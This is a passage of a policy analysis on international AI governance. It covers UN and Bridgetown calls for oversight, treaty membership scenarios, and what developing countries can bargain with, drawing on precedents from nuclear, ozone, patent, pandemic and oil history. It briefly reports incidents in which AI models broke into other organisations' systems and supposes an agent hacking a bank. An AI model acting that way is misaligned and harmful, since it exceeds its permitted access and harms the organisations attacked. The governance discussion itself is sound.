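Guterres used the occasion to go further, calling on states to develop an inclusive framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the close, he described the call from Bridgetown as one to "begin discussions" on such a framework. That is a much weaker request, which governments could meet by holding a single meeting.

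The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He expects countries to use it when they build their own safety institutions. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework and the fund.

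Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further than the text. allAfrica reports that she agreed, when asked, that an AI developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wants Barbados to have a "kill switch" for shutting out a developer's models in a crisis, and said that this "has to be a condition of the sale". Such a condition would be part of a contract between a buyer and a company, so it would bind the company without a treaty or the consent of its home state. A switch that cuts off a hosted service inside Barbados is cheap to provide, but it wouldn't stop an agent attacking from abroad. A promise to pay for damage would be worth most if the developer had assets that a Barbadian court could reach.

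The table sets these efforts against the four requirements.

| Effort | Who has consented | Clearest duty | Verification | Cost for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Protect human rights when public bodies use AI | Members' own reports | Criticism by other members |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No consent to rules sought | None | The panel gathers evidence | None |
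| Security Council | All UN members, through the UN Charter | None yet on frontier AI | Could order it | Could impose sanctions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join | Cooperation | None in China's proposal | Loss of favour or support |
| Norwegian-Finnish Call | 32 states, politically | None in law | Proposed for a future institution | Embarrassment |
| Paris Call | Its signatories, politically | Publish non-sensitive evaluation results | Anyone can check whether results appear | Embarrassment |
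| Bridgetown Call to Action | No parties | None | None | None |

### Do developing countries have the votes?

The case for pursuing binding rules despite this record is that developing countries have most of the votes in the UN, so they can propose a text and pass it. The law would then constrain strong states as well as weak ones. Strong states have a reason to accept it because an AI disaster would hurt them too.

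The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, enough for a two-thirds majority of all 193 UN members (129 votes). In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach, but it started work.

Those votes can create a panel, a conference or a draft treaty, but they can't make another country ratify a treaty. Many governments also lack the staff to turn a vote into a negotiating position. Gill, citing the World Bank, says high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Without experience of handling AI incidents, a delegation will find it hard to negotiate how to define them.

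The African Union, which has 55 members, could partly make up for this. Africa has 54 seats in the General Assembly, or 28%, and the union has had its own seat in the G20 since 2023. If its members agreed on a common position, a few well-prepared negotiators could speak for countries that can't afford their own AI specialists. African governments adopted a common position in 2024 on how international law applies in cyberspace. But Kenya and South Africa signed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal individually, while the European Commission signed alongside its member states.

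The African Union can also write treaties for its own members, but the process is slow. Its 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data didn't get the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect until 2023. A continental AI treaty could give regulators in Lagos and Nairobi the same rules and powers. But it wouldn't bind a developer's home state outside the union, and if it took as long, it would come too late for many generations of models.

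### Does law constrain the strong?

An international rule binds a strong state when that state has put the rule into its own law. If Congress turned a treaty into a statute, American regulators and courts would have power over American developers. A later president who disliked the statute would need to get it changed or face lawsuits for ignoring it. A statute is therefore harder to undo than an executive order such as the 2023 order on AI safety, which the next president revoked in 2025.

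Strong states can also refuse to join, weaken the text before signing it, or leave. According to press reports from the negotiations, the United States pressed for the flexible treatment of companies in the Council of Europe convention, which it has not ratified. In January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements. Leaving reduces a state's influence, but nobody imposed a penalty on the United States large enough to stop it. Law seems to constrain strong states mainly when their own institutions support the constraint, or when other members can withhold something those states value.

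### Do shared risks give the strong a reason to agree?

Alarm about AI has grown. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about it at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Grenada Chronicle reports that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower development of AI, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted it to continue at full speed. The summer's incidents, in which models broke into other organisations' systems, made the danger easier to explain to ministers.

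Rivals don't reach an agreement just because they are alarmed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI disaster would cost each home state $2 trillion and has a 2% chance each year. Strict safety duties would reduce that chance to 1.75% if one home state adopted them and to 1.5% if both did. Complying costs a state $4 billion a year if its rival also complies, but $30 billion if the rival doesn't, because the rival then gains ground.

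| | Expected saving | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the duties | $10 billion | $4 billion | Gain of $6 billion each |
| One adopts them alone | $5 billion | $30 billion | Loss of $25 billion for that state |

The two states would be better off if both joined, but neither would join alone. A state that secretly cheated while its rival obeyed could do best, since it would get the $5 billion reduction in risk and also gain on its rival. The home states would therefore need to be able to verify each other's compliance before anyone else's wishes mattered. A third party that both trusted could help, and this may be the most useful role for the international institution that Norway and Finland have in mind.

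The example also shows a weakness in the argument from a developing country's point of view. The United States and China could settle a narrow safety treaty without countries such as Kenya or Barbados, which would benefit from the lower risk but have no say in the terms. Shared risk also covers only some of what developing countries want. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa would not harm people in Washington the way an engineered pandemic would. Fear of a disaster gives a home state no reason to share revenue, chips or early access.

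### The consent objection

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues against governing American developers from abroad. His argument applies even more strongly to treaties than to national laws, because a treaty binds the United States only if it joins, while a national law at least applies to any developer that sells in the country. If the US government defends its companies whenever a foreign obligation becomes a real burden, as Leicht expects, it has no reason to ratify a treaty that imposes the same burden. In that case, countries that spend years negotiating such a treaty use up diplomats' time and goodwill that could have gone into getting better access to AI.

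Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. A year later Trump gathered American technology executives at the White House, where they agreed to a voluntary code of conduct.

The United States declined to sign the statement of the 2025 AI summit in Paris but signed the one from Delhi in February 2026, at the first summit in the series hosted by a developing country, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. This is weak evidence that the American position has changed, since analysts had expected a broad agenda and few strong pledges, and the statement endorsed secure AI without requiring it. It suggests that the United States will sign only texts that place no burdens on it.

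Companies can consent to international rules even when their governments don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their government didn't. A ministry can copy the Call's promises into a purchasing contract, as Mottley proposes for her kill switch, which would make them enforceable in court. But the companies that refuse to sign are likely to be the ones whose conduct most needs regulating. French President Emmanuel Macron wants to make accepting the Paris principles a condition of market access. This would pressure companies to accept the principles instead of leaving the choice to them, and it would work only if enough large markets took part.

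Leicht's alternative, staying close to the home state and bargaining for access, offers no firmer guarantee than a treaty. Chatham House concludes that alignment wouldn't secure the best models in a crisis, and Canada's experience in June 2026 supports this. That conclusion applies to quiet bilateral promises as much as to treaties, but a treaty at least leaves a public text that a later government can be asked to honour.

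The strongest reason for patience with a binding treaty is that the timing may improve. A developer's home state gives up least when an international duty matches one it already imposes. California already has an incident-reporting law, so a treaty limited to reporting would add little burden for American developers. A serious accident, or pressure from voters who want AI companies controlled, could bring federal law closer to what Norway and Finland propose. Governments rarely write a good treaty in the weeks after a disaster, so it is worth having a draft ready. This justifies a small team of lawyers and engineers, but not putting off domestic rules until Washington supports a treaty.

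Campaigners find even this pace too slow. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

### One treaty with different members

The value of a treaty depends so much on membership that the same text can be a real offset or almost nothing. Imagine one with four duties:

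- International inspectors test every frontier model before release.
- Developers report serious incidents to all members within three days.
- No member cuts off another member's users without six months' notice, except in an emergency that the inspectors confirm.
- Developers pay 0.5% of their revenue into a fund, which 100 developing countries share equally.

Assume American developers earn $200 billion a year and Chinese developers earn $20 billion, a ratio close to Epoch AI's estimate for the leading firms. Karsia, the invented country of 30 million people, ratifies in every case.

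| Home states that join | Models tested before release | Protection against a cut-off | Karsia's yearly share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | All frontier models | From both | $11 million |
| United States only | American models | From the United States | $10 million |
| China only | Chinese models | From China | $1 million |
| Neither | None, unless developers volunteer | None | $0 |

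If both home states join, Karsia gets tested models, early warning of accidents and $11 million a year, more than twice the $5 million that its own levy on subscriptions could raise at best. The home states are also less likely to retaliate, because they have agreed to the payments. The technology gap stays about as wide, since the money would buy only roughly 100 eight-chip servers at India's tender price.

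If only the United States joins, Karsia gets nearly all the money and is safe from a repeat of June 2026. The gain in safety is less certain, because Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by only about eight months. A dangerous ability that inspectors found in an American model might appear in a freely downloadable one within a year. American developers would also complain that the treaty held them back while their rivals carried on, and a new president might agree with them.

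The $1 million figure understates how much a treaty with only China would matter. Many governments would run Chinese open-weight models as their fallback, and Karsia's ministries would know that someone independent had tested them. The notice clause would add little for models they had already downloaded. Beijing could use its membership to present its models as the responsible choice, and Washington might treat Karsia as having sided with China.

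With neither, the treaty would bind Karsia and other deployer states to rules for developers, of which they have only a few local start-ups. Those start-ups would have to do the required testing while foreign competitors ignored it, which would widen the gap. The members could still exchange reports of incidents on their own territory, and a shared reporting form would make it easier for a foreign developer to cooperate with 100 governments than if each had its own. Regulators could secure those gains with a memorandum instead of a treaty.

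### Could binding rules freeze the gap?

Some people in developing countries worry more that a treaty will succeed than that it will fail, because it could bar others from catching up with today's leaders. A licensing system would let only approved developers train powerful models. A non-proliferation system, like the one for nuclear weapons, would restrict the spread of the models and the chips they depend on. Either system could also protect the public from dangerous capabilities.

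The worry that licensing would shut developing countries out is weaker at the frontier. Leicht estimates that a new frontier developer would cost about $500 billion, which would keep Nigeria out even without a licence fee. The danger is greater below the frontier, where countries can afford to compete and a badly drafted rule could restrict them.

A global licence that used the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations would put a Swahili model trained in Nairobi in the same category as the next American flagship, although only the flagship is likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. An H100 chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $11 million at India's tender price. A regional pool of 3,000 chips could do it in just over three months. The 3 million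 newer chips in Leicht's plan would take about an hour.

Regulators can avoid this by tying duties to what a model can do, or by raising the threshold as the frontier advances. Capability tests are harder to run, and they might still cover a model from a poor country, which would be right if the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

Limits on open-weight models would do more harm. Ministries that fear being cut off rely on these models, and they can't negotiate with a developer that has stopped releasing them. If open models trailed the frontier by eight months when a treaty ended new releases, the best one available two years later would be 32 months behind. That lag would matter most in computer security.

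The worry also has to be weighed against the restrictions countries already face without a treaty. American decisions about chips and Mythos 5 have limited their access, and they had no vote on those decisions. A treaty could improve on this if it gave members a right to defensive tools, notice before access is cut off, and help with testing in return for accepting limits on dangerous models.

The current texts only hint at such an exchange. The leaders who signed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" and access to trusted evaluation for every region, but they don't offer access to the models. According to Xinhua, Mottley argued at Bridgetown that all countries should get the chance to develop, test and use AI as they see fit. A licensing treaty without guaranteed access would make that harder.

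## Earlier bargains over technology and resources between weaker and stronger states

A treaty that gave developing countries access to AI in return for accepting limits would have precedents. Since the 1960s, weaker states have offered nuclear restraint, virus samples and oil in exchange for technology, medicine or money. Some of these bargains still deliver benefits, while others never have. The six below differ most in what the weaker side could withhold.

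### Nuclear restraint in return for technology and disarmament

Five states had tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more states from acquiring them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let those five keep their weapons while every other member promised never to acquire any. In return, members agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. The states without weapons could refuse to make that promise, but some states' promises mattered more than others'. The signatures of West Germany, Japan and Sweden mattered a great deal because they could have built a bomb, while Chad, which couldn't have, mattered mostly because its signature made the rule more universal.

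The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the duties of members without nuclear weapons more precisely than those of members with them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the uranium and plutonium held by members without nuclear weapons, and the agency can report violations to the Security Council. By contrast, the disarmament clause sets no deadline or numerical targets and provides for no inspections. Members could have pressed for better terms in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out. Instead, they extended it indefinitely in return for further promises, and so gave up their best chance to threaten to let it lapse.

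Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Only four states beyond the five the treaty recognizes have them today, and three of those four (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined. Members received reactors, medical isotopes and training. But after India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main nuclear exporters formed a group to limit sales of the most sensitive equipment, even to treaty members. In 2008 the group exempted India, which gained access to nuclear trade without accepting the treaty's limits.

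The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow negotiated cuts with each other. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, sued several nuclear powers for failing to disarm. In 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed the cases without deciding whether any of those states had broken a promise to disarm.

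### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries used most of these chemicals. But China and India expected to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and could have undone the rich countries' cuts if those refrigerators used CFCs. Both countries stayed out of the treaty at first.

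In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. *The road ahead*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, describes the fund as pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify. Developing countries also had ten years longer than rich countries to comply. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, a ban that INFLIBNET's *Montreal Protocol, 1987*, an Indian university text, describes as a way to compel outsiders to join.

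The money came slowly. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* complained in 1995 that India had expected about $2 billion and received just over $10 million, or 0.5%. The magazine later put India's receipts at about $40 million, second only to China's. Negotiators still argue over the amount. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that the members settled on $695 million in November 2026, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. That total is 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate.

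Even so, this is the most successful of the six bargains. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the secretariat. The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Of the protocol's 198 parties, 176 have ratified the amendment, allAfrica reports. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, and the fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That is a modest average of about $1.9 million per country.

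Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, links the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced its fund and technology transfer rules, but warns against copying it elsewhere. One reason is that a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and stood to profit from selling the replacements. The stronger states were therefore paying for a change that suited some of their own industry.

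### Seabed mining: a vote that the losers reversed

In the 1970s many governments expected mining companies to make fortunes from lumps of metal on the deep ocean floor, which only a few rich countries had the technology to collect. Developing countries couldn't withhold the metal, since it lies outside any state's territory. But they had a majority at the UN conference on the law of the sea, and investors wanted legal title to their mine sites that other countries would recognise.

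The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the conference adopted by 130 votes to 4, declared the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind". A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value, and a new International Seabed Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Miners had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, and member states had to help finance the Enterprise. Limits on seabed output protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

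The United States voted against the convention, and most other industrial countries declined to ratify it. By late 1993 it had the 60 ratifications it needed, almost all from developing countries. Hardly any of the countries it would bind were able to mine, and its members would have to pay for the new institutions themselves. In July 1994, four months before the convention took effect, governments agreed to a revision that dropped the compulsory technology sales, the output limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. The revision also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then ratified, but the United States still hasn't.

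The promised income had not arrived by the end of 2025 either, because the Authority had issued only exploration contracts and had no royalties to share. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, and a company applied for one within days. This is the most discouraging precedent for governments that hope to use their majority in the General Assembly to pass an AI treaty.

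### Drug patents and the threat to copy

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules in force since 1995 require most members to grant 20-year patents on inventions, including medicines. In 2000 a year's supply of HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient, far beyond most African health budgets. Each government grants patents for its own territory, so developing countries could withhold them. They could also issue compulsory licences, which let another company make a patented product without the owner's consent in return for a payment. These threats were credible because Indian companies already made the same drugs, and India did not yet grant patents on medicines. In February 2001 one of these companies, Cipla, offered a year's treatment for $350.

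In April 2001, after a public outcry, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law meant to make medicines cheaper. That November, WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that every member may issue compulsory licences and decide the grounds for them. American and Canadian officials had just threatened to override Bayer's patent on an anthrax drug after anthrax was sent through the post, which made it awkward for them to deny poorer countries the same right.

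Brazil used this right in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz. Merck charged it $1.59 a day and offered a 30% discount, but Brazil issued a licence and bought Indian copies at $0.45 a day. Thailand issued several licences around the same time. In response, the American company Abbott withdrew applications to sell seven new medicines there, and US trade officials moved Thailand to a watch list of countries with weak patent protection. AI developers and their home states can similarly withhold a product or apply trade pressure today.

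Countries that can't make drugs gained less. A 2003 WTO decision let them import copies made under another country's licence, but the procedure was so cumbersome that it has been used only once, for drugs sent from Canada to Rwanda. In 2022 the WTO also relaxed patent rules for Covid-19 vaccines. This had almost no effect, because vaccines were already plentiful and a company that wanted to copy one needed the maker's manufacturing know-how as well as permission.

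### Indonesia's bird flu samples

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, describes the underlying complaint that developing countries gave samples freely, while companies in rich countries used them to make patented products that the supplying countries couldn't afford.

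Indonesia was one of the countries hit hardest by H5N1 bird flu, so other governments needed its samples to track how the virus was changing. Its legal position was also plausible, because no treaty clearly obliged it to share samples when the dispute began, and the convention it cited gives states control over their biological resources. Fidler doubts that the convention's drafters had viruses in mind, since Indonesia was trying to eradicate H5N1 and had done nothing to cultivate it.

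The United States and Japan offered $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, for vaccine production and stockpiles, but this didn't end the stand-off. In May 2007 WHO's members asked its director-general to design a system for sharing benefits fairly. Indonesia resumed some virus sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

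Under the framework, a vaccine maker that wants samples from WHO's laboratories signs a binding contract with WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that companies typically promise to donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or to reserve that share at an affordable price. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, count 17 such contracts, which cover about 11% of the vaccine the world is likely to produce in a flu pandemic. In the best case, that would be 940 million doses in the first year. Companies have also paid more than $350 million, which has supported preparations in 86 countries.

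The money is an offset, because nothing suggests that companies would have paid it without the framework. The vaccines have been promised, but no flu pandemic has yet tested the contracts. Rawlings and her co-authors, who work for WHO, accept that an export ban by a country where the vaccines are made could stop deliveries. During Covid-19, when no such contracts existed, only 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated a year after vaccines became available.

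Indonesia's leverage also depended on the technology of the time. Companies can now design some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which laboratories often publish online. Hampton (2023) explains in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* that the framework requires a contract only for physical samples, so a new company could use the published data and owe nothing. Existing contracts still bind the companies that signed them, however they obtain the virus. Physical samples can also lose their value quickly. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, Brazilian law slowed foreign access to Zika samples in 2016, but the terms stopped mattering once the virus reached Puerto Rico and American researchers could collect their own.

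### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members are trying to extend the flu bargain to other dangerous diseases. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left pathogen access and benefit-sharing to a later annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until that annex is ready, and the agreement needs 60 countries to take effect (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*).

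The annex was due in May 2026, but members gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing designs. African governments want countries to keep control of their samples and raw data and to grant access only to users who accept binding terms. The EU wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with different conditions for different users. More than 80 countries have proposed standard contracts that would make sharing benefits a condition of access from the start. The EU and other industrial countries reply that such contracts could slow research and drive companies to avoid the system.

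There is also disagreement over whether withholding pathogens still works. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that it gives no reliable leverage, because companies can find the same pathogen elsewhere. He proposes that governments require companies to share benefits when they apply to sell a product. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Pakistan's delegate answered at the November 2026 talks that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Love's proposal would give the most power to countries with large markets, and the companies sell mainly to rich countries, which need the benefits less.

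The talks ended without an annex. Members again promised to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Governments have spent about 16 months negotiating this one annex, even though all of them had recently lived through a pandemic.

### Oil, and what nationalisation left unchanged

In the early twentieth century, foreign companies produced most of the Middle East's oil under concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over large areas for decades in return for royalties. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951. Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq increased production to replace it. In 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States overthrew Iran's prime minister, and foreign companies returned the next year.

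When Arab states imposed an oil embargo in October 1973, nobody could replace the missing oil. The members of OPEC, an alliance of oil exporters, produced more than half of the world's supply, and American wells had no spare capacity. The price rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 within months. By 1980 Saudi Arabia had bought out the American owners of Aramco, the company that produced its oil. The UN General Assembly had affirmed countries' permanent sovereignty over their natural resources in 1962, but most of the big takeovers came a decade later, when the market favoured producers.

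Ownership did not make oil-producing countries fully independent. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare this history with the "sovereign AI" that companies such as Nvidia now sell to governments. These countries mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. British companies' training schemes made local workers more productive but did not produce experts who could run an oil industry. Governments also lacked the skills to check what the companies were doing, so they had less control than their contracts implied.

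Yew and colleagues see a similar risk when Nvidia trains a country's engineers on its own software. A commercial licence for that software starts at $4,500 per chip per year. For the regional pool of 3,000 chips discussed earlier, that would add $13.5 million to a yearly bill of about $40 million. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much transferable skill a project leaves behind, much as Aramco now scores its suppliers on local training, research and wages.

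### What the successful bargains had in common

| Bargain | Weaker side held something hard to replace | Stronger side needed nearly everyone | Compliance was checkable | Payment was in the text | What the weaker side got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Only states able to build a bomb | Yes | For restraint, not disarmament | Technology, with no amount | Civilian technology, little disarmament |
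| Montreal Protocol | Yes, future demand for refrigerators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Money and new technology |
| Seabed mining | No, apart from legal title | No | Never tested | Yes, weakened in 1994 | No royalties |
| Drug patents | Patents, backed by Indian suppliers | No | Yes | Lower prices instead | Much cheaper HIV drugs |
| Flu samples | Yes, in 2007 | Yes, to track the virus | Mostly | Yes | $350 million and untested vaccine contracts |
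| Oil | Yes, by the 1970s | No | Yes | Yes | Ownership and large revenues |

The Montreal Protocol met all four conditions. Oil producers won the most money, and they did not need universal participation because for some years their customers could not do without their oil. The original seabed text had detailed payment terms but little else in its favour. Written terms therefore seem to matter only when the weaker side has some way to make the stronger side accept them.

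Drug patents fit the pattern least well. Brazil won partly because it could replace what Merck was selling, even though Merck could easily do without Brazil. Countries without a scarce resource can also gain strength this way. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* attributes Brazil's stronger position to its economy, technology and knowledge, and finds that benefit-sharing laws alone don't secure fair benefits. Six famous cases can't prove any of this, and conditions chosen after the results are known will always fit them fairly well.

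### Which conditions hold for AI

**The weaker state needs something hard to replace.** Oil companies went to the Middle East because the oil was there. Yew and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their comparison, that AI developers mostly come to developing countries to sell. They add that developers may also take data, labour and energy from their customers. But a single country's supply of these may be as easy to replace as Brazil's Zika samples were. Most countries acting alone probably don't meet this condition.

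Replacing the supplier is more promising. Open-weight models give AI buyers an alternative supplier, roughly as Cipla's pills did for buyers of HIV treatment. The comparison fails for closed models. A drug patent discloses the invention, so a competent chemist can often copy the pill once the law allows it. A compulsory licence for a closed AI model would give Brazil permission to use the model but not the file containing its parameters, which the developer keeps abroad.

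Protecting the ozone layer required nearly every country to take part, because a CFC refrigerator did the same harm wherever its owner lived. Frontier AI training, by contrast, takes place almost entirely in the United States and China, so those two states could limit it without anyone else's agreement. The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness, because a promise not to build a frontier model is worth little from a country that couldn't build one.

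This could change as training gets cheaper. A model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk already costs only about $11 million to train at India's tender price. If a small team could train a dangerous model in any country with a few thousand chips, the home states would need many governments to inspect data centres and turn such teams away. Those governments would then have something like China's leverage over the ozone treaty in 1990, but only because the danger had spread. The home states might prefer to restrict chip exports rather than pay for cooperation.

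Compliance with environmental and nuclear agreements is easier to check than compliance with limits on AI models would be. Scientists can measure the gases that the Montreal Protocol controls, and in November 2026 its members were still discussing why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries report producing. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, and inspectors who don't have access to it can't measure what it can do. Payments are easier to check because auditors can verify developers' revenue.

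AI is better suited than seabed mining to a treaty that pays developing countries. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention shared out the profits of a mining industry that didn't yet exist, while AI developers already earn billions of dollars. But no current international text on frontier AI gives developing countries a fixed share of that money or guarantees them access to models.

The flu framework offers the most practical model for such a guarantee, because WHO signs its contracts with companies and doesn't need each home state to ratify them. A group of countries could similarly ask developers to reserve a share of their computing capacity for hospitals and emergency services. But WHO had virus samples to offer in return, and the countries would need something developers wanted as much. They would also face a risk that Rawlings and her co-authors worry about with vaccines. An American order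 like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 would override the contract just when the countries needed it.

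## Coalitions: pooling markets, inputs and votes

WHO got binding promises from vaccine makers because it controlled virus samples they wanted. Developing countries that bargain jointly over AI would also need something to withhold, and enough members willing to withhold it at the same time.

### Measuring bargaining strength

A state's bargaining strength is how much the other side would lose if the state refused to deal, relative to how much the state itself would lose. In an invented example, a country stops selling a metal to chipmakers. In the first month the chipmakers lose $300 million and the country loses $100 million in exports, so the country can hold out longer. By the sixth month the chipmakers have found other suppliers and lose only $20 million a month, while the country still loses $100 million. The ratio of losses has shifted from three to one in the country's favour to five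 to one against it.

How quickly this happens depends on market share and also, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), on the cost of switching, the time needed to approve a substitute, buyers' stocks and the time needed to build new capacity. The paper adds that export restrictions encourage buyers to stockpile and develop alternatives. A country that carries out its threat may therefore weaken that threat for next time.

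### What developing countries could withhold

Users in developing countries are clearly valuable to AI developers. In November 2025 OpenAI gave a year of a paid ChatGPT plan to anyone in India who signed up, and Google and Perplexity gave away subscriptions through Indian phone companies. The US government also has reasons to want these users. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls emerging economies crucial consumers and suppliers of AI, and says the United States has a narrow, probably shrinking opportunity to shape how the technology spreads.

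India has made only limited use of this interest. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, its technology minister announced two sets of voluntary commitments, one of which is meant to set up a platform for anonymised data and aggregated insights, according to ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment*.

Developers can also replace even a large user base more easily than one might expect. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht warns that a country without a profitable sector that uses AI could quickly become unprofitable to serve with a full range of products. If the compute shortage he predicts occurs, developers will probably drop free users first. Pooling helps because ten markets together can make a rule worth following when no single market could.

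Minerals look like a stronger source of leverage, but the Democratic Republic of Congo was not seeking AI when it used them in 2025. The country mines more than 70% of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries and alloys rather than AI chips. It stopped exports in February 2025 to raise prices and replaced the ban with quotas that October, by which time the price had risen steeply. When it offered American companies preferential access to its minerals in December, it was seeking investment and help with security.

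Refining usually gives a country more power than mining does. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, attributes this power to near-monopolies over refining, which governments exploit through export licences rather than prices. China holds such a position for many of the metals in electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare earths. It suspended them within weeks as part of a truce in which the United States suspended a rule extending its technology restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

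Countries that only mine ore can't easily copy this, and some have given up the option. In its 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to ban or cap exports of rare earths to American buyers. Indonesia promised to lift its restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States.

Sites and electricity for data centres are valuable mainly to developers who need to build quickly. Leicht argues in *The Delhi Gap* that developers are rushing to install the next few years' compute, and that hosts will have much less to offer once those data centres are running. Most developing countries are badly placed to benefit. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026), so developers are used to building elsewhere. Developers can also switch to another site in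 the same region. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, many investors built across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

In the clearest bargain of this kind, the United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to host a large campus for OpenAI and its partners. It also promised to fund data centres in the United States, and it won American approval to import advanced chips. Chatham House describes the UAE as aligning with Washington from a position of strength. The UAE had both money and energy, which most developing countries can't match.

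Data work moves even more easily than data centres do. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform where people label data for the American company Scale AI, shut out its Kenyan workers at short notice. Training people for more skilled digital work may not help. Leicht (*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, AI Frontiers, 2025) expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage, partly because AI is likely to disrupt those jobs most.

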